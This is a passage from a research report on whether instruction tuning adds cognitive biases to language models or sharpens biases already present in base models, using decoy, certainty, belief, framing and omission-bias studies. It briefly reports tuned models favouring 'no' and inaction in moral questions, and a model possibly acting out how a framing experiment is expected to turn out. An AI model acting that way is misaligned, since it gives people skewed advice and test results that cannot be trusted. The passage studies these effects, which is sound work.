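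Differences between the base and tuned models' prompts are a problem mainly for Mistral. Mistral-Instruct was given its developer's chat template and an instruction to answer briefly with only its choice, while base Mistral was given the question followed by "Answer:".

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tested how much such a difference matters by comparing how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted people's moves in bargaining and similar games. With each model in its usual format, the base models won 9.7 comparisons for each one they lost. The ratio was 5.0 when both models got plain text and 5.3 when both got the chat template, so the format changed the size of the base models' lead but did not reverse it. Two looser wordings failed completely because the base models gave too little probability to the permitted answers.

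*The One-Word Census* (2026) met the same difficulty when it measured how much models' one-word answers vary. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the spread fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after supervised tuning. The paper warns that part of that drop comes from the model learning to answer at all.

### Where the DaVinci models came from

The GPT-3 comparison also starts from the wrong model. DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 are OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which both belong to the GPT-3.5 series. The short note *GPT-3.5* describes this series as trained on a blend of text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. According to OpenAI's model index for researchers, the base model in the series is code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 is an InstructGPT model based on it, and text-davinci-003 is an improvement on text-davinci-002.

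OpenAI therefore did not make either of the other models by tuning DaVinci. A difference between DaVinci and DaVinci-003 could come from tuning or from the newer pretraining, which included a large amount of code.

The labels for the two tuning stages are also only approximate. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and on model outputs that its labelers had scored 7 out of 7, so human ratings had influenced this model before any reinforcement learning.

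Nobody can now rerun the GPT-3 part of the study. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw all three models on January 4, 2024, and that requests for "davinci" would automatically go to a replacement called davinci-002. OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes that replacement as a base model without instruction training, so it is not the paper's DaVinci-002. Anyone who runs the original code with the old names, or looks for DaVinci-002 in OpenAI's current list, could easily test the wrong model.

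### The decoy effect and the last option

DaVinci scored −0.17 on Decoy Cheaper and DaVinci-003 scored 0.08, which looks like a reversed bias. Itzhak and colleagues explain the negative score themselves. DaVinci was the base model that chose the last option almost every time, and a model that always does so scores

1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17

It gets the same score when the target is the expensive product, where DaVinci scored −0.15. DaVinci's choices did not depend on the products, so there was no real bias for tuning to reverse.

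The correction may even have produced this tendency. "Brand 3" is probably rarer than "Brand 1" after a bare "Answer:", and dividing by a smaller probability gives a higher score. DaVinci's uncorrected probabilities would show whether this happened.

A model that stopped choosing by position and showed no decoy effect would rise from −0.17 to zero, which is about two thirds of the increase. The remaining 0.08 is an average over products, only some of which showed a significant effect. When the researchers gave DaVinci-003 one format example, its two decoy scores were 0.00 and 0.03, neither of them significant.

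Adding the two decoy scores helps to check whether the other base models also chose by position. In the control version, a model that does not choose the cheaper product chooses the more expensive one, so the two control shares add up to 1. If both scores use the same control questions, their sum is

share choosing the target when it is expensive + share choosing it when it is cheap − 1

A model whose choices don't depend on the content of the options scores 1/3 + 1/3 − 1, or −0.33. A model that never chooses the decoy and whose other choices are unaffected by it scores 0, however often it chooses expensive products. A positive score means that, on average, the decoy makes its neighbour more likely to be chosen.

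| Family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.32 | −0.21 (DaVinci-002), 0.06 (DaVinci-003) |
| T5 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Mistral | −0.02 | 0.21 |

DaVinci's sum is almost exactly that of a model choosing by position, but T5's is not. T5 scored 0.02 with an expensive target and −0.15 with a cheap one, which sum to −0.13. A model that ignores the content of 39% of the questions and has no decoy effect on the rest would have the same sum, but it would score about −0.07 in each arrangement. Position can therefore explain less than half of T5's negative score, and it cannot explain why Flan-T5 ended up at 0.20 instead of zero.

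Flan-T5's scores depend heavily on its choices without a decoy. It chose the more expensive product in nearly 100% of the control questions, so when that product was the target, the share of answers choosing it could only fall. Itzhak and colleagues found that it fell by 18 points because Flan-T5 sometimes chose the decoy, which was even more expensive. When the target was the cheaper product, its control share was close to zero and the score could only rise. Anything that weakened Flan-T5's preference for expensive products would then have looked like a decoy effect.

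That preference is evidence against pure sharpening. To score −0.15 on Decoy Cheaper, T5 must have chosen the cheaper product in at least 15% of the control questions, while Flan-T5 chose it in almost none. Unless the scoring correction explains the difference, the top choice changed on a substantial share of questions that had no decoy. In the regression described earlier, this would appear as an intercept, a preference for expensive products that tuning added with or without the cue.

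Flan-T5 may also have a real decoy effect. When it chose the expensive target less often, it chose the decoy instead, so it seems to have chosen the cheap product more often only when the decoy was next to it. It is unknown whether T5 already had a hidden tendency of this kind.

Mistral gives the clearest evidence of an added decoy effect. The base model's sum is close to zero, so its choices probably depended on what the options said, although a real decoy effect could have offset some choices made by position. Mistral-Instruct's sum is 0.21. Its Decoy Expensive score rose significantly, from 0.03 to 0.24, whereas sharpening predicts no rise. The evidence is fragile because the tuned score was significant for only some products, and Mistral-Instruct's decoy scores on the real-estate questions fell as the researchers added format examples.

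No newer study appears to have compared the decoy effect in a base model and its tuned version. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) examines how 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between price and quality, but all are instruction-tuned. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that 12 models rejected options that were clearly worse than another, whereas Flan-T5 did not always reject them. The 12 models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the odds between the existing ones. The decoy effect is only one of the choice patterns that violate this principle.

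A repeat of the decoy experiment could use the design of *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026). That study tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions about numerical estimates, with the options in several orders.

### The certainty effect

DaVinci-003's certainty score of 0.67 is the highest in the study, and DaVinci's is 0.00. Both versions of these questions have two options, so a model that always picks the last one chooses the $3,000 option half the time in each version and scores exactly zero. If DaVinci chose by position here too, its score doesn't measure its attitude to certainty, and the gap between the two models doesn't show that tuning created the bias.

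A preference for the last option can hide a bias the model already has. Suppose that, before any effect of position, a base model's log-odds for the target are −0.3 in the control version and 0.4 in the treatment version. If position then adds 3 to the log-odds of the last option, the model always chooses that option and its bias score is 0. If tuning removes only the position preference, the top choice differs between the two versions and the score is 1. Tuning has not added any preference for certainty, but sharpening still could not have produced this change, because it would have strengthened the position preference along with everything else.

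One way to look for such a hidden leaning is to give the model format examples. DaVinci's score stayed low with the unrelated examples described earlier, such as the choice between two shirts. This is some evidence against a hidden leaning, provided the examples also stopped DaVinci from choosing by position.

The two tuned DaVinci models can be compared without the missing base model. Both answered the same questions in short text. If OpenAI had made both by only sharpening code-davinci-002, they would have the same top choices and therefore the same scores, even with different exponents. They scored 0.24 and 0.67, so at least one of them differs from their common base model by more than sharpening.

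This does not prove that RLHF added a preference for certainty. DaVinci-002's decoy sum of −0.21 would fit a model that ignored the options on 63% of questions. If it did the same with the lotteries, its certainty score of 0.24 would come entirely from the other 37%, where the score would be about 0.65, close to DaVinci-003's 0.67. The match may be a coincidence, because a model can also get a negative decoy sum by choosing decoys, but it shows how much of the rise could come from better reading of the question. DaVinci-003's certainty score also depends on the prompt format, dropping from 0.67 to 0.43 with one example.

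The format examples remove most of the evidence that tuning added a certainty bias to Mistral. With them, base Mistral's certainty score rose to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without them. An example question about shirts is unlikely to teach a model to prefer sure money, so base Mistral probably had the bias already and needed help with the format. Mistral-Instruct's score also rose with examples, however, so a gap may remain when both models get the same ones.

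T5 is the only base model with a significant certainty effect in the main experiment. Flan-T5's score is 0.08 higher, but the difference is not significant. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky list both scores beside those for OLMo-7B, whose score fell after tuning.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart provide the closest newer evidence on risky choices. They compared pairs of base and tuned models on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, each answered by 28 to 31 people, and scored both models by the probabilities they gave the permitted answers. They kept only pairs in which both models gave those answers at least 80% of the probability on average. In the 90 remaining pairs, tuned models matched the human choice rates better than base models by 2.2 to 1.

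Sharpening could explain this result as well as an added preference could. Uniform sharpening preserves the order of the questions by how likely the model is to choose a given lottery, but it changes the spacing between those probabilities, and the measure of agreement (Pearson correlation) depends on that spacing. A tuned model may also predict people's choices better because it handles expected values better. To measure the certainty effect, researchers would have to pick out matched pairs of lotteries like the $3,000 and $4,000 example.

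Buchanan and Foster found that fine-tuning could give a model a risk attitude chosen in advance. Tuning could therefore plausibly add a certainty effect, but ordinary instruction data may not contain anything that would produce one.

### Belief bias

All three base models scored close to zero on the belief questions, and most tuned scores were well above zero. The highest scores were 0.50 on Belief Valid, from Flan-T5, and 0.65 on Belief Invalid, from DaVinci-003. Format examples did not raise the base models' belief scores to these levels.

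A score near zero is ambiguous here too, because a model that calls every argument valid, or every argument invalid, scores zero on both measures. Accuracy on the arguments in made-up words would show whether a base model can tell valid from invalid at all. Itzhak and colleagues found that bias rose with accuracy among the GPT models, as one would expect if the weaker models were barely following the task. The exception was GPT-4, which was the most accurate of them at 84% but had lower belief scores than DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003.

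Lampinen and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that base models lack belief bias. They tested base models from Google DeepMind (Chinchilla) and Google (PaLM 2), along with tuned models and people. All were more accurate when the believable answer was also the correct one, mainly because they tended to call arguments with believable conclusions valid. The two belief scores leave out invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as the one about diamonds. These are the clearest cases of this error, so the scores could miss a bias that a base model has.

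The sample is also small. The 672 treatment questions come from about 48 arguments, each presented in seven templates and two premise orders. If the arguments divide evenly, each score compares 12 real-world arguments with 24 in made-up words. In the worst case, a model answers every version of an argument alike, and the standard error is around 0.18 for shares near 50%. DaVinci-002's Belief Valid score of 0.19 is barely larger than that, while Flan-T5's 0.50 is nearly three times as large.

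Newer work shows that tuned models can have little belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on arguments where belief and logic agree and on arguments where they conflict. Twelve models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed, and the largest gap was 47 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The gap was below one point for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. The paper does not compare base models with their tuned versions, so the small gaps could reflect better reasoning or different tuning.

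### Verdicts by bias and model family

| Bias | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect | Undecided | Undecided | Fits a signature |
| Certainty effect | Undecided | Fits sharpening | Fits sharpening |
| Belief bias | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The cause of all three bias changes in GPT-3 is undecided because DaVinci is the wrong starting model and ignored the options in at least the decoy questions. Pure sharpening of code-davinci-002 cannot have produced both tuned models, but the study cannot show whether tuning added a bias or only taught the models to use the options.

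The "fits a signature" verdict for Mistral applies to its Decoy Expensive score, as its Decoy Cheaper score hardly moved. The two "fits sharpening" verdicts are weak because the certainty difference for T5 was not significant and the match for Mistral depends on using different prompts for the two models. Both families could still have an added preference of moderate size.

The belief scores of Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct would count as signatures if their base models could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Researchers can still check this, because T5 and Mistral-7B are publicly available. They would need to give both models in each pair the same prompt and format examples, and read the probabilities of the two answers directly. They would look first at accuracy on the arguments in made-up words.

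## Two near-neutral base models that tuning moved in opposite directions

Tuning moved some biases in opposite directions in OLMo-7B and T5, although both base models had shown little bias. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky used this pair to ask whether such differences come from the base model or the instruction data. OLMo is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The T5 scores come from the earlier study of GPT-3, T5 and Mistral. An asterisk marks a score that differs significantly from zero.

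| Model | Certainty | Belief Valid | Belief Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (base) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OLMo (tuned) | −0.13* | −0.32* | 0.53* |
| T5 (base) | 0.09* | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17* | 0.50* | 0.39* |

The certainty and Belief Valid scores fell in OLMo and rose in T5, while Belief Invalid rose in both. The tuned models differed in both base model and instruction data, so the table alone cannot show which difference mattered.

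### Swapping the instruction data

To separate the two, the researchers tuned each base model on its own dataset and on the other's, which gave four combinations. They call this design cross-tuning. Flan-T5's dataset, Flan, contains more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single instruction and answer. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants.

They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which gave 12 models. The seed determines random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. To save computing time, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2, and they used LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

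Each model was then tested for 32 biases. Thirty came from Malberg and colleagues' collection, with 1,000 test cases each, and the other two were the certainty effect and Belief Valid. Each model's 32 scores are treated as a point in space, so models with similar biases lie close together. The models should cluster by instruction data if that data determines their biases, and by base model if the base model does.

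The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits by comparing each model's average distance to the rest of its own group with its average distance to the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means no separation. The researchers repeated the analysis with separate scores for 6,000 individual scenarios. Asterisks again mark significant results.

| Models grouped by | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores |
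|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104* | 0.066* |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034* |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The base model clearly matters more than the instruction data here, but the clusters are loose. On the 32 scores, two models with the same base were on average 11% closer together than two with different bases. Sharing instruction data made models only 4% closer. The paper also reports the Calinski-Harabasz index, which can be converted into shares of variance. By this report's own calculation for 12 models, the base model accounts for a little over a fifth of the variation between tuned models, the instruction data for about a seventh, and a random split for about a tenth. Itzhak and colleagues write on their project page that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines" a model's bias pattern, which is too strong a claim for these figures.

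The "pretraining" difference in this comparison also includes differences in size (11 billion parameters for T5 and 7 billion for OLMo), architecture and training text. The experiment shows that something about the base model matters, but it can't identify which property.

A second comparison avoids some of these problems. It uses six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters, which other groups had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by base model and 0.014 for grouping by instruction data. LoRA is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that grouping by base model scored higher. With only six models, however, there are just ten ways to form two groups of three, so even a perfect split by base model would arise by chance one time in ten.

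### Certainty and belief scores by seed

Training the same model on the same data with another seed could change a bias greatly. On the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns, T5 tuned on Flan scored 0.34 with one seed and −0.37 and −0.51 with the other two. Averaging over seeds helped only partly, since the averages correlated with the original tuned models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in the original scores for OLMo and about a third for T5.

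The two biases from the starting contrast came out as follows.

| Base model and data | Certainty, by seed | Belief Valid, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 |
| OLMo, Flan (swapped) | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5, Flan | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |
| T5, Tulu-2 (swapped) | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 |

Most of the swapped models kept the direction associated with their base. Of their 12 scores, 10 are negative for OLMo or positive for T5. On Belief Valid, all six OLMo scores are negative and all six T5 scores are positive. Swapping the data hardly changed the averages.

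The certainty scores are much less convincing. They average −0.04 for OLMo and 0.09 for T5, a difference of 0.13 with a standard error of about 0.07. OLMo's score originally dropped to −0.13, but even the three runs with its own data average 0.00.

The size of a bias also depended heavily on how the model was tuned. T5 tuned on Flan averaged 0.10 on Belief Valid, while the original Flan-T5 scored 0.50. The researchers had first checked that their LoRA models recovered at least 85% of the original models' improvement on MMLU. T5 passed this check but reproduced only about a quarter of the rise in Belief Valid, so similar general ability does not guarantee similar bias. The gap could come from LoRA or the smaller dataset.

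### OLMo's shift towards "invalid"

OLMo's two belief scores both moved towards the answer "invalid", although one fell and the other rose. They moved in opposite directions because each uses the correct answer as its target, and that answer is "valid" in one case and "invalid" in the other. Tuned OLMo called valid arguments "invalid" 32 percentage points more often when they were about real objects than when they used made-up words (a score of −0.32). For invalid arguments, the same difference was 53 points (a score of 0.53).

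A simple calculation, original to this comparison, separates this shift from the extra correct answers that belief bias would produce:

shift towards "invalid" = (Belief Invalid − Belief Valid) / 2

belief effect = (Belief Invalid + Belief Valid) / 2

| Model | Shift towards "invalid" | Belief effect |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo (base) | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| OLMo (tuned) | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| T5 (base) | 0.03 | 0.00 |
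| Flan-T5 | −0.06 | 0.45 |

Most of OLMo's change is a single shift towards rejecting arguments about real objects. Flan-T5 has almost no such shift, and its scores look like ordinary belief bias. On this reading, tuning increased the belief effect in both models, far more in Flan-T5, rather than giving them opposite belief biases. It also made OLMo more likely to answer "invalid".

A single shift in log-odds could account for both OLMo scores without any belief effect. Suppose that when arguments use made-up words, tuned OLMo calls 5% of the valid ones and 32% of the invalid ones "invalid". Adding 2.4 to the log-odds of "invalid" for arguments about real objects raises these shares to 37% and 84%, which reproduces both scores to within about a point. The starting shares are invented, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

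Both scores leave out valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones. OLMo's answers to these would settle whether it has belief bias. If it simply tends to reject arguments about real objects, it should reject both kinds more often than the versions about made-up objects. If it has belief bias, it should reject the arguments with unbelievable conclusions but accept those with believable ones.

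The paper's results by seed do not include Belief Invalid scores for the swapped models, so the same calculation is not possible for them. Their consistent difference on Belief Valid could be a difference in belief bias or in how readily they answer "invalid". Running more seeds would not distinguish between these or increase the small number of arguments behind each score, because every run answers the same questions.

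### Why an origin in pretraining is not sharpening

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky conclude that cognitive biases come from pretraining and that tuning makes only minor adjustments to them. Their project page describes the biases as "surfaced, not introduced, by finetuning". This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the base model determines the direction in which tuning moves a bias. The second, which is the sharpening account, is that tuning merely sharpens choices the base model already makes.

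The swapped models support the claim about direction, strongly for Belief Valid and weakly for certainty, but the base scores do not support the claim about sharpening. Only T5's certainty score looks like a visible bias that grew, and its rise was not significant. OLMo's certainty score started at zero. On Belief Valid, each tuned model's score had the opposite sign from its base model's, although the base scores were too small to establish a true reversal.

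The variation between seeds gives a test that does not use the base scores. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.15 on certainty with one seed and 0.16 with another. By the same argument as for the two tuned DaVinci models, two runs that only sharpened OLMo would have the same score if it came from their top choices. The earlier study by Itzhak and colleagues scored its tuned models this way. If the newer study did too, at least one of these runs did more than sharpen OLMo.

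The clusters cannot be used to distinguish the two claims because they contain only tuned models. Sharpening would put models with the same base together, but so would any tuning process whose effect depends on the base. Adding the two base models to the plot would be an easy check. If tuning only sharpened them, and every model answered in the same format and was scored on its top choices, all the versions of OLMo would lie exactly where base OLMo does.

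A base model can determine the direction of a bias that tuning produces even if it has no bias itself. Suppose two base models give "valid" and "invalid" equal probability for every argument, whether it uses real objects or made-up words. Tuning on the same data then teaches both to check arguments carefully. If one model applies this mostly to arguments about real objects and the other mostly to arguments with made-up words, each will call that kind of argument valid less often. The biases are opposite because the models generalized differently. Sharpening could not have produced either bias, because neither base model favored an answer.

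### Looking for a leaning below the top choices

The base models could still have had leanings that did not show in their top choices. Suppose base OLMo's log-odds for "valid" are 3 on a valid argument in made-up words and 2 on the matching argument about real objects. It answers "valid" both times, so its bias score on this pair is zero, but real objects already make "valid" less likely. Sharpening with α = 2 doubles the log-odds to 6 and 4, and the score stays at zero. If tuning instead subtracts 2.5 from both, they become 0.5 and −0.5. The model now rejects only the argument about real objects, and its score is −1.

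In that case the bias would come from the base model, and tuning would have added no cue-dependent preference. The change would still not be sharpening. It would appear in the intercept of the regression described earlier, as a general shift away from "valid" that revealed a difference already present in the base model.

The base models' near-zero bias scores may reflect trouble with the questions, as DaVinci's may have, and so may hide a bias. On MMLU, OLMo scored 28.6% and T5 scored 23.0%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. T5 also learned to fill gaps in text rather than continue it, so a question followed by "Answer:" is an unfamiliar task for it.

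Researchers could look for a hidden leaning by measuring log-odds in the base and tuned models, as described earlier, and comparing the average gaps between treatment and control. For Belief Valid, such a leaning would make the base model's gap negative in OLMo and positive in T5.

Sharpening also predicts the size of the gap. If the control questions give an α of 2 and base OLMo's gap is −0.3, the gap after tuning should be −0.6. A measured gap of −2 would leave most of the change unexplained, even though the base model already leaned in that direction. If the base gap is zero, with a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a leaning that sharpening could amplify into the measured gap, the direction must come from how the model learns during tuning. The 12 tuned models would make this a fairly demanding test, because each base gap would have to predict six results.

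### Later evidence on hidden leanings

No later study appears to have made this measurement for OLMo and T5, but two papers from 2026 looked for hidden leanings in other base models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. Four of five base models switched to the cued answer less than 5% as often as their tuned versions did.

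The researchers then ran the same prompts through each tuned model's base model. They tested whether the base model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) separated the prompts on which the tuned model had switched its answer from those on which it had kept it. Activations can predict which questions are hard even without a cue, so the researchers repeated the test with the cues removed. In the four base models that rarely switched, the cue improved the separation by only 0.01 to 0.09, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This looked like evidence against a strong hidden leaning.

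A few months later, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that the prompt format had hidden cue-following in base models. Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, which left few correct answers for a cue to overturn. In plain text, most of the base models followed cues. With both models in chat format, tuning seemed to increase cue-following in four of the six pairs. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

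They also tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, it then followed cues at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. So unrelated data can bring out a tendency that a base model already has in another format. This is close to what Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky mean by surfacing. It is not sharpening, because the model could not answer the questions until tuning had changed many of its top choices. Whether certainty and belief biases behave the same way is unknown, but a base score from a single format is weak evidence that a leaning is absent.

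In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) counted how often tuning keeps the base model's most common answer. They gave Olmo-3-7B, a newer OLMo model, 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They called a model biased on a request if one answer made up more than 65% of 30 samples. They also placed each request in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the model still gave the same answer.

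The instruction-tuned model's favourite answer matched the base model's for 62.3% of its most persistent biases, but for only 20.7% of its least persistent ones. The butterfly request fits sharpening well, since "Monarch" went from 93% of the base model's answers to 100% of the tuned model's. The request for a random number does not fit, because the base model answered 1 every time, while the tuned model answered 42 in 73% of samples. The instruction data contain an example with the answer 42.

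Sharpening would produce a match nearly every time, apart from differences due to wording and sampling. Sampling could matter a good deal. For example, the base model gave its most common answer only 15% of the time when asked for a random anime character, and with 30 samples, chance could easily determine which answer is most common. The true rate of agreement may therefore be higher. These requests also have no control and treatment versions, so they test for repeated answers rather than cognitive biases.

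### Preference optimization

The controlled swap covers only instruction tuning, and biases can keep changing afterwards. Vo and colleagues classed Olmo-3-7B as biased on 17.8% of requests as a base model, 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the increase after instruction tuning came from answers that changed when the request was reworded. After these later stages, the base model could have less influence on cognitive biases, or the reward could push every base model in the same direction.

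The two sources would be harder to separate in preference optimization, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 10 open reward models and concluded that they inherit biases about human values from the models they were built on. A preference that tuning adds could therefore come from the pretraining of a different model, the one the reward model was built from. To find out, researchers would have to separately vary the base model being tuned, the preference data and the reward model's base.

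## Framing effects and the preference for inaction and "no"

The experiment that swapped instruction data also measured the framing effect, and OLMo and T5 separate more clearly on it than on certainty. But Itzhak and colleagues report framing scores only for tuned models, so the scores cannot show whether tuning strengthened the effect.

| Base model and data | Framing score, by seed | Average | Original tuned model |
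|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, Flan (swapped) | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.47 | – |
| T5, Flan | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| T5, Tulu-2 (swapped) | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.13 | – |

The base model seems to matter a good deal for framing. Among the retrained models, the lowest OLMo score is above the highest T5 score, and swapping the data moved the averages by no more than 0.05. The researchers treat any score within 0.088 of zero as neutral, so two of the six retrained T5 models had no clear framing effect. The original tuned models do not fit this pattern. Flan-T5 scored 0.44, higher than the original tuned OLMo and four times the average of the T5 models retrained on a sample of the same data.

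This spread is some evidence against pure sharpening in T5, for the same reason as the spread in OLMo's certainty scores. If the study scored top choices, sharpening alone could not have produced versions of T5 with scores as far apart as −0.06 and 0.44. Tuning may still have weakened a framing effect that base T5 already had, and base OLMo could have scored anywhere from zero to 0.5 or more.

### Gain and loss wording in current models

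Framing still affects recent models. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave recommendations about situations described in gain, loss and neutral wording. Switching from gain to loss wording changed the recommendation in 2,153 of 6,644 cases, or 32%. Of these changes, 1,301 were from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 were from "yes" to "uncertain", so 92% were one step towards "no". A general preference for "no" cannot explain this by itself, because it would apply equally to both wordings.

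More information does not reliably remove the framing effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* let models open cards with further details about the options. In a balanced comparison, the gap between gain and loss wording was within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Wording still influenced the model in 10, and 6 were inconclusive. The study left out reasoning models because earlier work had found them largely insensitive to gain and loss wording.

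These studies measured tuned models, and a tuned model's score alone is not enough to distinguish sharpening from an added preference. Suppose a tuned model picks the safe option 73% of the time when the wording describes gains and 27% when it describes losses. If the base model picked it 60% and 40% of the time, sharpening with an α of about 2.5 would produce those figures. If the base model instead picked it half the time under both wordings, tuning could produce the same figures by adding 1 to the log-odds of the safe option in gain wording and subtracting 1 in loss wording.

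A tuned model with no framing effect is just as ambiguous. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the sure option under both gain and loss wording, so its framing effect was close to zero. When the prompt named the effect, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. The paper suggests that the model may have learned how a framing experiment is supposed to turn out and acted accordingly. But the near-zero effect could also hide a difference in log-odds, since strong sharpening can push both shares close to 100%.

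Direct comparisons of base and tuned models on framing are harder to find. *CogBias* mentions in passing that instruction-tuned models are sometimes more sensitive to gain and loss wording, which is worth checking. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a much larger comparison by Binz and colleagues, using about 26 million responses from hundreds of psychology experiments. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, base models predicted people's answers better than their tuned versions did.

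One possible reason is that tuned models give less varied answers than people do, which sharpening would explain. The researchers therefore compared accuracy on tasks with a fixed set of options, and the tuned models were still worse. If accuracy means how often the model's top choice matches the person's answer, sharpening cannot lower it, so tuning must have changed some top choices. The result pools many kinds of experiment and does not show which way framing effects moved.

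### Moral dilemmas asked in two ways

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied a related inconsistency by asking people and language models the same moral questions in different but logically equivalent forms.

The first study compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the material as 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. The second study reworded the dilemmas and recruited 474 new participants. The third used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and had 491 participants.

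The models showed a strong omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. People have a weaker form of this bias. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing.

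The models' 50% does not mean that they were indifferent. If these averages described a single typical question, their log-odds would be 0 and 4.9. An altruistic leaning of about 2.4 and a leaning towards inaction of about 2.4 would produce both figures, because the two cancel when helping requires action and add up when it does not. (This calculation is original.)

The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. 404 Media reports that in the Reddit scenarios, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. Cheung and colleagues report that most of the models had this bias and that people did not. An earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as an exception.

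### How a preference for "no" imitates a framing effect

404 Media uses the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" ask about the same choice, so anyone who answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other. A second situation separates a preference for "no" from a preference for inaction. You are already sitting with the roommate and the meeting is about to start, so helping means staying where you are.

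The example below is original, and its numbers are invented. The base model leans towards inaction by 0.5 in log-odds and has no preference between the words "yes" and "no". The last two columns show the model after tuning that only sharpens it and after tuning that only adds 1 to the log-odds of "no", respectively. Each figure is the probability that the model chooses to help.

| Question | Answer that means helping | Base | Sharpened, α = 3 | 1 added to "no" |
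|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: do you leave to help? | Yes | 38% | 18% | 18% |
| On the call: do you stay on it? | No | 38% | 18% | 62% |
| With the roommate: do you go to the meeting? | No | 62% | 82% | 82% |
| With the roommate: do you stay and help? | Yes | 62% | 82% | 38% |

Sharpening strengthens the omission bias, but the model still gives consistent answers to each pair of questions. The added preference for "no" makes "no" the more likely answer to all four questions. In the first situation, the chance of helping rises from 18% to 62% when only the question changes. A researcher who recorded only the decisions, not the words, would report a framing effect of 44 points, even though tuning did not change how the model weighs the call against the roommate.

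The result of the regression described earlier therefore depends on how researchers code the answers. If the target is helping, the shift is −1 on the first question and +1 on the second. With the first question as the control, the regression would show an added, wording-dependent preference of 2. If the target is the word "no", the shift is +1 on both questions and appears as the intercept. Researchers should fit the line with both codings. A constant shift under the second coding points to a preference for the word, or for whatever always accompanied it.

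A weak preference for "no" in the base model changes the prediction. The model's top choice is "no" under both wordings only if its leaning towards "no" is stronger than its leaning towards acting or not acting. Sharpening multiplies both leanings by α, so it cannot change which dilemmas meet this condition. A base leaning of 0.1 towards "no" would never outweigh the table's leaning of 0.5 towards inaction, however large α became.

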